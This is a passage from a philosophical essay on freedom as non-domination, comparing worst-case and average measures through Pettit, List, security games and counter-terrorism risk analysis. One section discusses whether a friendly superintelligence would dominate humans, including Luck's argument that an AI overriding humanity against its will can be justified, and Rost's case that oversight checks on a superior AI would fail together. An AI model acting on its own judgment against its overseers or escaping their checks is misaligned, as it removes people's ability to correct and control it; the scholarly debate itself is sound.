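What F requires depends on how we read the word "if". On the weakest reading, F requires only that i's actual preference prevails, so a contented slave can satisfy it. This covers a single cell of Pettit's table. On a stronger reading, F also requires that society would follow i if she changed her mind while everyone else stayed the same. This covers the friendly column, which is as far as Berlin's argument goes. Adding the box extends the requirement to every change in other people's preferences, and so covers the whole table.

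List also distinguishes a person's capability set, the options open to her in a given world, from her rights set, the options open to her in all the relevant worlds. The well-treated Henry has x and y in his capability set, but they aren't both in his rights set. The citizen has both options in both sets.

Passing a law doesn't by itself add anything to a person's rights set. A statute against theft describes how people ought to behave, but on a street without police they may steal anyway. If regular patrols catch every thief immediately, theft is no longer a real possibility, and List says the law then rules. Similarly, a declaration that Henry may choose between x and y doesn't protect his choice unless someone can stop a master who ignores it. In the minimum measure, q(d) for a hostile master stays at zero if nobody enforces the right.

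### What happens when everyone wants a guarantee

So far only one person has needed protection. List adapts a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to show that protecting two people can create a conflict. Suppose a constitution must guarantee each of them the final say over just one pair of options, whatever anyone prefers, and must also respect unanimity by ranking one option above another whenever everyone does. If every combination of preferences is possible, no constitution can meet both demands.

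Two neighbours, Ann and Ben, are enough to show why. Each would quite like a dog and strongly dislikes the idea of the other having one. From best to worst, their rankings are:

- Ann: only Ann has a dog, neither does, both do, only Ben does.
- Ben: only Ben has a dog, neither does, both do, only Ann does.

Ann and Ben each have the final say over whether they have a dog. If Ben has one, Ann would rather have one too, so society must rank "both" above "only Ben". If Ann has none, Ben would rather have one, so society must rank "only Ben" above "neither". But Ann and Ben both prefer "neither" to "both", so society must rank "neither" above "both". The ranking is circular, so society can't act on it.

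The circle appears because each neighbour cares more about the other's dog than about his or her own. If such meddlesome preferences are rare, an occasional failure is acceptable to someone who averages, but not to someone who wants a guarantee in every possible world. List considers shaping society so that these preferences never arise, but he doubts anyone knows how to ensure it. Republicans could also give up the unanimity requirement. List thinks this would be fairly easy if the requirement is only about economic efficiency, and much harder if it expresses respect for what all citizens want.

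List concludes that the scope of people's freedom, meaning how many options they have, trades off against its robustness, meaning how securely those options are guaranteed. In one of his examples, a country with little redistribution but a strong culture of charity might give poor people more options than a welfare state would, since taxes and state benefits can discourage private giving. But only the welfare state would guarantee the options it gave them. Someone who treats freedom as non-interference can accept less robustness in return for more scope. Republicans include robustness in their definition of freedom, so they can adjust only the scope, and List worries that fully guaranteeing every option may leave people with very few.

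He presents this as a challenge to republicans, not a refutation. Republicans object only to arbitrary interference, and his analysis leaves out that part of their theory. If Ann and Ben had an equal say in a rule against dogs, the rule might not dominate either of them. A republican could then give up some guarantees to individuals without giving up non-domination, though she would have to explain what counts as an equal say.

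### Goods that need robust provision

In later work, especially *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), Pettit argues that freedom is one of many goods with this structure. Telling someone the truth today benefits her, but to give her honesty you must also be disposed to tell her the truth even if it became awkward for you. Respect likewise involves leaving people alone, and requires that you would still do so if your mood or interests changed.

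Goods such as honesty are hard to capture in an average. Suppose one acquaintance tells you the truth 99% of the time, because they rarely gain anything by lying to you. Another would never lie to you but is mistaken 5% of the time. If you only want to know when the train leaves, the first is the better one to ask. But only the second is honest with you, and you can't tell that from how often each gives a true answer.

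Woollard (2018), in *Not Quite Non-Consequentialism*, reports that Pettit rejects the common claim that an action can do good only through what it causes. Suppose Henry's kindly master signs the papers that free him, and Henry spends the next day exactly as he would have anyway. On Pettit's view, the master has still done Henry a great deal of good, because Henry no longer needs the master's permission.

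However, some robust goods don't need protection against every disposition the other person might have. A good friend would support you if you lost your job or fell ill, because she is fond of you, and few people would think the friendship better if a court could enforce it. Her support has to survive changes in circumstances while her affection stays much the same. A master whose kindness would survive any provocation also offers something quite robust. But the freedom republicans want has to survive a change in the other person's feelings. The theory of robust goods shows that what would happen in unlikely cases can matter now, but it takes a further argument to show that those cases must include a change of heart.

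### A master that never turns

No human master is that reliable, but some writers on artificial intelligence have imagined a machine that would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Many people who worry about such a machine hope to make it friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that we would be unfree even if they succeeded completely. He starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky, and answers that we would still be pets even if our owners were kind.

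Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might avoid dominating us. It might interfere only when this was in our interests, but a benevolent dictator could do the same and would still dominate us. It might ask what we wanted and do it, like a civil service. Sparrow thinks this is better but still not enough. A government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can check it when its reasons fail to convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to overthrow it.

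The hardest case for Sparrow's view is an AI that is guaranteed never to want to harm us. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions about liberty to their limits, but says we would still be unfree because the machine could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm us. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and wonders whether a machine with that limit would still be an agent. Fixing its motives would also be dangerous, since its idea of our interests might be wrong.

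With such a guarantee, the probability of a hostile disposition is zero, so the average depends only on how the AI behaves when it is friendly. The minimum is zero if the hostile disposition is in the set considered, and high if it isn't. Sparrow includes it if the AI could want to harm us but never will, and leaves it out if the AI can't want to. That is a fine distinction for the minimum to depend on. If engineers gave a machine a desire to serve us and a desire never to change its desires, its lasting friendliness would follow from how they built it. Whether it could have wanted something else depends on how much of its construction we imagine being different.

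### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also give us a reason to want God not to exist. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, from which Swinburne derives perfect goodness. Such a God would be benevolent, but we couldn't control him, overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. Luck also uses the comparison to answer Sparrow's doubt about agency. You are presumably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, but you are still an agent. Likewise, Swinburne's God can't want anything immoral, and philosophers don't usually deny that he is an agent.

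Anyone who would be glad to learn that God exists must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which humanity grows decadent and fearful with the help of a friendly AI, and decides to strike first at any alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. The AI stops us if it can act against our interests; otherwise we end up destroying or dominating all sentient life. Luck thinks it is clearly better if the AI stops us, even though it then dominates us. He thinks we should want "optimal freedom", which is as much freedom as we can have while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when it is right to do so. He compares this with the uncontrolled power parents have over their children. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some such power, because children need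 care and intimacy that would be impossible without it. Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children in this respect, only that domination is sometimes permissible.

This leaves much of Sparrow's case intact. Luck accepts that a friendly AI would reduce our freedom, and denies only that this settles whether we should want one. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, as long as we recognise what we would be giving up. The alien story also isn't a clean test, because the aliens can be dominated too. A republican who counts the aliens' freedom as well as ours has a reason, on republican grounds, to prefer the future in which the AI intervenes.

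The comparison with God raises a deeper problem for anyone who uses the minimum to measure non-domination. If God can't want to do wrong, he seems to meet Sparrow's own condition for leaving us free. Luck would answer that God still dominates us, because we don't control what he does. But then domination no longer requires a disposition under which we would be harmed. If we measure outcomes by whether God wrongs us, the minimum is as high as it could be, even though we have no say in what he does. A high minimum and control usually go together because human beings with power over others can change their minds. When an agent can't, we can have a high minimum without control, and republicans have to decide which of the two they care about.

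### Whether anyone could check a superior mind

For the tenant, the remedy was a lease that a court would enforce. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that such a remedy depends on the two sides having roughly comparable minds, a condition people rarely notice. A judge can follow a landlord's reasons and tell when they are only a pretext. Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. He assumes that it at least tries to fulfil its mandate, that human institutions have a legal power to override or dissolve it, and that they must renew its authority at regular intervals. He thinks serious problems remain even then, because citizens can't contest an arbitrary interference unless they can tell that it is arbitrary.

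Rost compares this with a central bank, which usually knows more about monetary policy than the politicians who oversee it. The bank may explain its decisions poorly, but a legislature can still question its officials and replace them. These checks work fairly independently, so one can hold when another fails. Rost argues that with a superintelligence they would weaken together, because they all rely on the overseers' ability to judge its performance. As an invented example, if three checks each miss an abuse 20% of the time and fail independently, all three miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they always fail together, all three miss it 20% of the time.

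Rost concludes that we need new normative theory here, and that better institutional design won't be enough. He is considering a single superintelligence, and he allows that several with different aims might keep one another in check. People can also sometimes catch an agent interfering without understanding it. A tenant doesn't need to follow her landlord's reasoning to see that he has changed the locks. But interference also includes misrepresenting someone's options, and people might never notice a much cleverer agent doing that.

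## The case for the minimum: opponents who respond to the defence

Republican theorists object to a power over others even if its owner never means to use it. Game theorists also measure security by the minimum, but they start from an adaptive attacker who certainly means to do harm. A burglar tries the door that somebody left unlocked, however rarely burglars have tried it in the past.

### The security level

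A player's security level is the best result she can guarantee whatever the others do. She can secure it by following maximin, the rule Harsanyi criticised.

Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin, in *On guarantees, vetoes, and random dictators*, use security levels, which they call guarantees, to compare ways of making a group decision. They treat all the other members as one hostile opponent who moves after you. Suppose three colleagues must choose one of six candidates for a job. Under the usual voting methods, two of them can impose the third's least favourite candidate by ranking all six in the opposite order to hers. If instead each colleague vetoes one candidate and they draw lots among the rest, the worst the other two can do is veto her two favourites. She vetoes her least favourite, which leaves her an equal chance of getting her third, fourth or fifth choice.

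Her guarantee is useful even if her colleagues aren't hostile. Someone who makes her best reply to what the others do can't end up with less than her security level, because she can always fall back on the safe strategy. In any Nash equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy, so everyone gets at least their security level, as Bogomolnaia and colleagues point out, and in many games everyone gets more.

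In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so an opponent who does as well as he can for himself also does as much harm as he can to the defender, whether or not he bears her any ill will. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if two players each have a finite number of moves and can choose among them at random, the most that one can guarantee herself equals the least that the other can hold her to. This amount is her security level, and against a competent opponent she should expect to get that and no more.

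### Two sites and one guard

Suppose one guard protects two sites, worth 10 and 4. She spends a share c of her time at the first and the rest at the second, and she prevents any loss at the site where she is. The expected loss is 10(1 − c) if trouble comes to the first site and 4c if it comes to the second. Since these are losses, planning for the worst means keeping the larger of the two as small as possible.

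If the danger is fire, and a fire would break out at the first site with probability 0.2 and at the second with probability 0.8, the expected loss is:

0.2 × 10 × (1 − c) + 0.8 × 4 × c = 2 + 1.2c

Any time she spends at the first site raises the expected loss, so she should stay at the second (c = 0), where it is 2.

Now suppose the danger is a thief who has been watching her. He sees that nobody is ever at the first site, goes there, and takes all 10. The probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 may accurately describe past fires, or even past thefts, but she can't use them to predict what he will do once she has acted on them.

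She does best against him by making the two sites equally attractive:

10(1 − c) = 4c, so c = 10/14 = 5/7, and the loss is 20/7, or about 2.86

If she spent less time than this at the first site, he would take more on average by going there, and if she spent more, he would take more by going to the second.

| Share of time at the first site | Expected loss to chance | Expected loss to an adaptive attacker |
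|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 5/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4 |

The thief has a guarantee of his own, which illustrates von Neumann's theorem. If he picks the first site with probability 2/7 and the second with probability 5/7, he expects 5/7 × 4 = 2.86 when she is at the first and 2/7 × 10 = 2.86 when she is at the second.

Her guarantee holds even if he knows that she spends five-sevenths of her time at the first site, as long as he doesn't know where she is tonight. If she followed a rota and he had a copy, he would wait for an evening when she was at the second site and take 10. If she had to stay at one site permanently, her best choice would be the first, and she would lose 4.

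Equalising the losses is a kind of insurance. It raises her loss from 2 to 2.86 if the danger is chance, an increase of 0.86, and lowers it from 10 to 2.86 if the danger is an adaptive attacker, a reduction of 7.14. If r is the probability that she faces an attacker, her average loss from staying at the second site is 2(1 − r) + 10r = 2 + 8r, which reaches 2.86 when r is about 0.107. Someone who averages will therefore equalise the losses if an attacker is more than about 11% likely. Someone who goes by the minimum will equalise them even if the chance is one in a million, so the objection about how much caution gives up still applies to her.

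### Opponents with aims of their own

So far, the thief and the guard have valued each site equally. Suppose the first site holds famous paintings, which would be hard for him to sell, and the second holds cash. The sites are then worth 2 and 6 to him but still 10 and 4 to her. He expects 2(1 − c) from the paintings and 6c from the cash, so he prefers the cash when c is above 0.25.

If she knows this, she can spend 26% of her time with the paintings and the rest with the cash. He goes for the cash and usually finds her there, so her expected loss is 4 × 0.26 = 1.04. If she had planned for the worst case, she would spend five-sevenths of her time guarding paintings he doesn't want. He would still go for the cash, and her expected loss would be 2.86.

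The guard may not know what the thief wants, though. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) studies a defender with this problem. She divides her resources among several locations, and the attacker sees how she has divided them, but she doesn't know his preferences. If the guard keeps c at 0.26 and the thief turns out to value the sites as she does, he takes the paintings and her expected loss is 7.4. The two plans have the same expected loss when the chance that he shares her values is 2/7, or about 29%. So relying on his motives lowers her expected loss only if she is more than about 71% sure of them.

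Rass (2015), in *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)*, doubts that defenders can be sure of an attacker's motives, which "may deviate from our imagination to an arbitrary extent." He looks for the best defence against anything the attacker could do, rational or not, and deliberately ignores evidence about which actions are likelier. He recommends this only when the data are missing, untrustworthy or inaccurate. The method protects only against actions that someone has thought to list.

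Most powerful people share some interests with those who depend on them. A landlord usually wants rent, and his tenant wants to stay, so he has no reason to search her lease for the clause that would hurt her most. The minimum still measures how badly he could treat her, but he doesn't benefit from reaching it as the thief benefits from finding an empty building. When interests are mostly shared, following maximin can be absurd. Two drivers meeting on a narrow road both want to avoid a collision, but either can guarantee that only by staying at home.

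### The counter-terrorism dispute

Terrorists seem more like a thief who wants what the guard is protecting than like a chance hazard, and in the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, American risk analysts argued over how close the likeness was. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide a limited budget among many sites against either chance or a strategic enemy. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money on the sites where it does the most good, while the best policy against a strategic enemy is to spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing the budget proportionally.

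A defender who spreads her money can still do best by leaving some sites unprotected. Suppose the guard becomes responsible for a third site worth 1. If she divides her time in proportion to value, she spends 10/15 of it at the first site, 4/15 at the second and 1/15 at the third. An attacker who values the sites as she does goes to the first and takes 3.33 on average. She does better to keep her old schedule and never visit the third site. The attacker can then take only 1 there, and an average of 2.86 at either of the others.

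Several American methods for setting priorities calculated risk as threat (the probability of an attack) times vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) times consequence. In the guard's case the threats would be 0.2 and 0.8, and she would go to the second site if she followed the formula. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argues that estimating such threats directly can give ambiguous or mistaken answers when the enemy plans and adapts. The formula also omits correlations among its three terms, which matter if attackers pick targets for their weakness or value. Cox prefers two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence. She then chooses the defence that leaves her best off after that response, as the guard did when she equalised her losses.

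The argument became a public quarrel over biological weapons. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment that ranked 28 pathogens and other biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. According to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), analysts drew an event tree, a diagram of the steps from the decision to attack to the casualties. Experts then assigned a probability to each step, including the terrorists' choice of target and pathogen, much as engineers would assign one to a reactor failure.

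DHS had asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to review the assessment. In its 2008 report, the council called this treatment of terrorists' decisions "a fundamental problem". The reviewers said that the probability of an intelligent enemy choosing a given course of action should be an output of the analysis, not an input. They also found mathematical errors and needless complexity, and advised DHS not to base any decisions on the assessment until it had corrected these faults.

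The reviewers proposed three replacements, all of which calculate what terrorists would do to achieve their aims. In one, the defender first invests in precautions that the attacker can see, the attacker responds, and the defender then uses what she has bought to limit the damage.

Parnell and colleagues, who all served on the review committee, illustrate the problem with September 11. Before the attacks, they say, experts would have given small probabilities to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center as a target and planes as weapons, and multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the danger look insignificant. This argument isn't entirely fair to the event tree, because any one detailed plot is unlikely in advance, and an analyst is supposed to add up the risks from thousands of plots before deciding whether the total is small. The stronger complaint is that the terrorists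 chose their plot because the defences against it were weak, and probabilities fixed in advance can't reflect that.

In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, Parnell adds that treating an enemy's decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may make them look too small. The guard who trusted her records made both mistakes. She thought the second site was more exposed and expected to lose 2 when she was about to lose 10.

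In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) objected that two of the proposed models amounted to "worst-case based planning" because they assumed that terrorists know which choices will do the most damage. A biological attack involves many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and DHS said that even the government's own models, after a decade of work, couldn't always predict the consequences. Realistic models would need data on what terrorists believe the consequences would be, and nobody has those data. DHS also said that its experts had already taken terrorists' aims and reasoning into account in their probabilities. Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had accepted at a meeting that this was possible.

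DHS was probably right that the models portrayed terrorists as too clever. But its defence of the probabilities works better for describing the present danger than for deciding what to do about it. An analyst who knows terrorists well may give an excellent estimate of how likely they are to choose anthrax today. Once the government has stockpiled a treatment for anthrax, that estimate is out of date, and the analyst has to predict how they would react. DHS pointed out that its own simpler analysis had matched 75% to 80% of the rankings, but two methods can agree about today's risks without either predicting that reaction.

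### How an estimate can defeat itself

Brown, who had also served on the committee, and Cox (2011) give several small examples of what can go wrong in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In one, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they are probably too difficult, so he carries out the third. The two attacks the experts ranked most likely therefore have no chance of happening. In another example, the attacker has no idea what will work, so he copies whatever the defender's experts think is most likely to succeed. Their top choice comes true, but it would have done so even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

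The attacker may do his own research, so keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, he can carry out only one of two attacks and wants it to succeed. Attack A would work with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and either would kill a million people if the defender did nothing. The defender can protect strongly against one attack, which would cut the deaths from that attack to 100,000, or less strongly against both, which would cut the deaths to 200,000 whichever attack the attacker chose.

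A conventional analysis recommends strong protection against B, because B looks like the attacker's best choice. But suppose he can find out beforehand whether B would work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would and uses it. Otherwise he turns to A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Protecting only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while protecting against both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000).

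Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can't learn anything useful, and one who can research both attacks and picks A if both would work. Their figures imply these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can find out | Strong protection against B | Weaker protection against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

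If the defender doesn't know which row she is in, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the plan whose largest expected loss is smallest. Here that plan is to protect against both, which limits expected deaths to at most 144,000. This method takes the worst case only over what the attacker might know, and within each row it still averages over whether the attack would work.

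The average loss from protecting against both again depends on how likely the bad rows are. If the only possibilities are that he can learn nothing and that he can find out about B, weaker protection against both loses an extra 60,000 lives in the first case and saves 36,000 in the second. It is better on average only if the chance that he can do the research is above 62.5%. The third row changes this a good deal, because protecting against both saves 198,000 lives there.

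Brown and Cox's last example shows how past attacks can mislead a defender who has counted them correctly. In the invented records, 46% of type A attacks succeeded but only 11% of type B, so she strengthens her defences against A. She doesn't know that elite attackers made most of the type A attacks and ordinary attackers made nearly all of the type B. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their type A attacks and 91% of their type B, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% and 10%. B was the easier attack for both groups, so by pushing them from A to B, she roughly doubles each group's success rate.

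### Estimating what the attacker will choose

These examples discredit probabilities that stay the same whatever the defender does, but they don't show that she should give up averaging. David Banks, another member of the review committee, developed an alternative with David Ríos Insua and Jesús Ríos in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). The defender looks at the problem from the attacker's side. Because she is unsure what he wants and believes, she gives probabilities to his possible aims and beliefs. She then works out what he would do in each case if she adopted a given defence, and combines the results into a probability for each attack. She repeats this for each defence and picks the one with the best average outcome.

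Suppose the guard thinks it 90% likely that the thief wants the cash, and 10% likely that he values the sites as she does. If she spends less than a quarter of her time with the paintings, he will go for them whatever his taste, so the probability of an attack there is 1. If she spends between a quarter and five-sevenths of her time there, only a thief who shares her values will go for them, so the probability drops to 0.1. In that range her expected loss is:

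0.1 × 10 × (1 − c) + 0.9 × 4 × c = 1 + 2.6c

She should therefore choose c just above a quarter. At 0.26 her expected loss is about 1.68, compared with 2.86 if she equalises. This loss is an average, but its probabilities change with her choice of c, as the National Research Council had asked.

The method also answers DHS's complaint that terrorists don't know which attack would do the most damage, because the defender can model what they believe. But it needs probabilities for someone else's private thoughts, and a clever thief can also exploit it. If he knows that she infers his tastes from his behaviour, he might steal only cash for a year, wait until she has moved most of her hours to the second site, and then take the paintings. She could allow for this by modelling his model of her, but he could do the same, and she has to stop somewhere. The equalising schedule doesn't depend on anything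 he has done, so he can't manipulate it.

### Attackers who miss the best target

Real attackers also make mistakes, and computer scientists led by Milind Tambe tested how much this matters. They had designed patrol schedules for the police at Los Angeles International Airport, using games in which the defender commits to a random schedule and the attacker observes it before striking. In the experiments, volunteers played the attacker, and the researchers compared how well different schedules protected the defender.

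In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (2010), James Pita and colleagues had 218 people play 2,960 games based on the airport. They compared six ways of choosing the schedule, including maximin, and varied how much of it the volunteers could observe. The most successful method earned the defender significantly more than the existing methods did. It allowed for two human weaknesses. People who have seen little of a schedule tend to assume that the guards are spread evenly, and people often settle for a target that is only nearly the best.

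*Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2011), by Rong Yang and colleagues, uses quantal response, a model in which people choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one. The probability that an attacker chooses a target is proportional to e^(λg), where g is his expected gain from it and λ measures how carefully he chooses. If λ is 0, he chooses at random, and as λ grows, he comes closer to always choosing the best target. Schedules built on this model did better against volunteers than the leading method at the time.

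Pita and colleagues then produced a more cautious method called MATCH, which limits the defender's loss from any mistake by the attacker in proportion to the attacker's own loss, without trying to predict the mistakes. MATCH beat the quantal-response schedules, suggesting that defenders might do better without a model of human choice. Thanh Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013), with 547 people and 11,102 games. Their improved quantal-response model, which estimated how much weight people give to the reward, the penalty and the chance of meeting a guard, significantly outperformed MATCH. Some of the players were security intelligence experts, who chose more rationally than the online volunteers. The model still did better against them than a schedule that assumed perfect rationality, but its advantage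 over MATCH was smaller.

The guard's two sites help to explain why it can help to model an opponent's mistakes. Suppose first that the thief wants exactly what the guard wants to keep, and that λ is 1, an arbitrary value. Her best schedule is to spend about 75% of her time at the first site, which lowers her expected loss from 2.86 to 2.81. If he chooses perfectly, she loses 3. The model therefore gains her very little in pure conflict, and she might reasonably ignore it.

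His carelessness matters much more if he prefers cash. With c at 0.26, his expected gains are nearly equal, at 1.48 from the paintings and 1.56 from the cash. A perfect chooser takes the cash, but the careless one goes for the paintings 48% of the time. This raises her expected loss from 1.04 to about 4.09, which is worse than the 2.86 she could have guaranteed. If she allows for his carelessness and spends half her time at each site, her expected loss is about 2.36.

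A mistake by the attacker can hurt the defender if he attacks a target that he hardly wants but she values highly. Maximin protects her against such mistakes as well as against a brilliant attacker. But the experiments suggest that it is too cautious against ordinary people, since a fairly crude model of how they choose did better. However, volunteers playing for small sums may not resemble terrorists, who can spend months studying one target, and the experts' results suggest that the model's advantage shrinks as attackers become more skilled.

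### Attacks that don't pay

Some attackers leave the weakest point alone because finding it costs too much. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why most internet users come to no harm each year, when many choose poor passwords and neglect other precautions, and the usual view that an attacker needs to find only one weak link implies that almost everybody should be in trouble. They answer that a criminal who attacks millions of people at once has to make a profit on average, so an attack that would work on some of them may still lose money overall.

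One of their examples is a bank customer whose password is the name of her dog. Suppose a criminal has a list of a million accounts, and the name of the owner's dog would open one in a thousand of them, yielding $500 each time. (These figures are invented.) He can expect 50 cents per account. If it costs him a dollar to find out each dog's name, he would spend $1 million to steal $500,000, so he doesn't try, and the thousand vulnerable accounts go unopened.

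A bank that judged by the minimum would count those thousand accounts as having no security. An average would show that they are fairly safe for now, and the bank could probably spend its money better elsewhere. But their safety depends on the criminal's costs. If a new program found the names for 10 cents each, he would spend $100,000 to steal $500,000, and all thousand customers would lose their money in the same week. An average based on last year's thefts would not reflect this risk, although one that modelled the criminal's profits might.

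The argument also applies only to people who attack strangers in bulk. A customer's former husband targets one account instead of choosing among a million, and he already knows personal details that a stranger would have to guess, such as the dog's name.

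## Which dispositions enter the minimum

Republicans and game theorists both need a set of dispositions before they can find the lowest chance in it. The example has so far included three dispositions for the landlord, but he could conceivably hate his tenant so much that he would burn the building down and go to prison for it. No lease would then save her home. If this disposition belongs in the set, the minimum is 0 with or without a lease, so the minimum no longer gives her a reason to want one.

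### How the set changes the ranking

Adding a disposition to the set can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. The tenant's two arrangements, A without a lease and B with one, score as follows as the set grows:

| Landlords in the set | Minimum under A | Minimum under B | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent only | 0.99 | 0.95 | A |
| Benevolent and indifferent | 0.80 | 0.94 | B |
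| Benevolent, indifferent and hostile | 0 | 0.90 | B |
| All of these and the arsonist | 0 | 0 | Neither |

A tenant who judges a lease by its worst case should refuse it if she considers only benevolent landlords, and has no reason to prefer it if she considers every conceivable landlord. Including an arsonist hardly changes the averages. If one landlord in five million is an arsonist, the average outcome falls by less than a millionth, with or without the lease.

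Other people could also take the tenant's home or her life. A stranger could push her in front of a train, and a mob could drag her out of bed. If every conceivable disposition of everyone with that kind of power counts, the minimum is 0 almost everywhere, and a well-run republic scores no better than a tyranny. Anyone who wants to use the minimum has to leave some dispositions out and explain why.

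### Gaus's general

*Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* (Bryan, 2021) quotes an example from the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order through the 1990s as a hobby. Gaus grants that the missiles made Gaus himself a little less secure than he thought. But he had never heard of the general, who had never affected any of his choices, so he finds it absurd to say that he became freer on the day the general gave the missiles up.

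The republican theorist Frank Lovett argues that domination requires a social relationship, in which people have to take account of each other when they decide what to do. On that view, the general dominates nobody, because nobody takes account of him. Bryan disagrees, because people can depend on someone without knowing it. A woman is still in a manipulator's power if he rearranges her options without her knowledge.

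Bryan therefore accepts that the general did make people less free. He still excludes earthquakes, because nobody intends them. He also excludes obstacles too trivial to affect anyone's standing as a citizen, and threats that would arise only if human psychology suddenly changed. None of these exclusions covers the general, but Bryan treats him as a symptom of weak institutions. The general could keep his missiles because regulation was lax and enforcement poor, and people in countries with good missile defences may be safe from him anyway. Governments can improve regulation, enforcement and defences, so people needn't remain unfree.

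Bryan responds the same way to an example from the political theorist Paul Sagar. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, could raise its prices sharply whenever it liked, and Sagar thinks it implausible that this possibility alone makes everyone in the world unfree. Bryan says republicans should accept that it does and demand global rules to restrain such powers. But these rules would narrow what citizens can decide by voting, and Bryan admits this is a serious problem for republicans, who also want citizens to control their governments.

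The diagnosis works better with a separate minimum for each powerful agent. Against the landlord, the tenant's minimum is still 0 without the lease and 0.90 with it, because the general's missiles enter q(d) at their actual probability, just as the exploding boiler does. Against the general, her minimum is 0 with or without the lease. The two scores show that the lease protects her from the landlord but not from the general, whereas a single minimum over both men would be 0 whatever lease she had. However, many of these separate minimums will be 0, and a government can't tell from the zeros whether to start with missiles or leases. Pettit's own answer is that it should guard against the likelier interference first, which makes that decision depend on probability again.

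### Coalitions that could always form

Scoring agents separately also requires deciding what counts as an agent. The political theorist Keith Dowding raised what he called the coalition problem, that other people could always band together against anyone. Simpson (2017) develops it into a dilemma in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can interfere with him alone, though any two can together. If one master wants to interfere and the other two are benevolent, the slave is clearly at the mercy of those two, because either could change his mind and join in. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated even if all three are benevolent. Two masters would have to change their minds instead of one, but the slave still has reason to flatter them, and only their goodwill protects him.

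Simpson's real-world case is a Dalit, a member of the group once called untouchables, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. Within living memory, villagers in parts of India lynched Dalits for this. Suppose everyone in this village has come to reject the caste system, and the man no longer thinks about the danger. Only their own convictions now restrain his neighbours. Pettit says a powerful person's convictions don't make anyone else free, so by his standard the villagers dominate the man.

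A republican might answer that only an agent with a will of its own can dominate, and that a few neighbours who have agreed on nothing aren't an agent. Simpson replies that republicans can't give this answer, because they rely on the people to resist a government that turns on them, and the people aren't an organised agent either. Holiday-makers on a beach who could form a human chain to reach a drowning swimmer have the power to save him before anyone links arms. Nobody is free in either case, because if citizens have this kind of power over the state, then neighbours have it over the man at the well, and if citizens lack it, the state dominates everybody.

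He concludes that freedom must depend partly on other people's virtue, so republicans have to let some inner restraints count. The set of dispositions over which the minimum is taken would then leave out those that decent people don't have. But if the kindly master is decent enough, the set would also leave out his cruelty, and republicans would lose the example they started from.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer that a group that could become able to attack someone is not yet able to. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past many people's homes. Any two residents acting together could overpower her. But even if two of them want to, each must know that the other does, and each must know that the other knows. They also need an obvious time and place to meet. Asking around for an accomplice is risky in a healthy society, so most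 pairs never get that far, and the jogger has no reason to flatter everyone who lives by the park.

The white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century didn't have this difficulty. If all of them knew that the others would back anyone who ordered a black customer to leave, they had the power to throw him out even if no one gave the order. Lovett and Pettit say such a group does dominate. They also think citizens can be ready to resist a coup without being ready to attack a random individual. People who care about the constitution would probably turn against anyone who proposed the attack.

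The three masters are a harder case for Lovett and Pettit, since two of the masters could agree after only a short conversation. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave may have good reason to fear the masters. But they say that if the masters haven't met the conditions for acting together, the slave fears the probability that they will, and he isn't dominated yet. This makes his freedom depend on whether the masters have had that conversation, although he may have to be just as careful around them either way.

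### A model of the coordination problem

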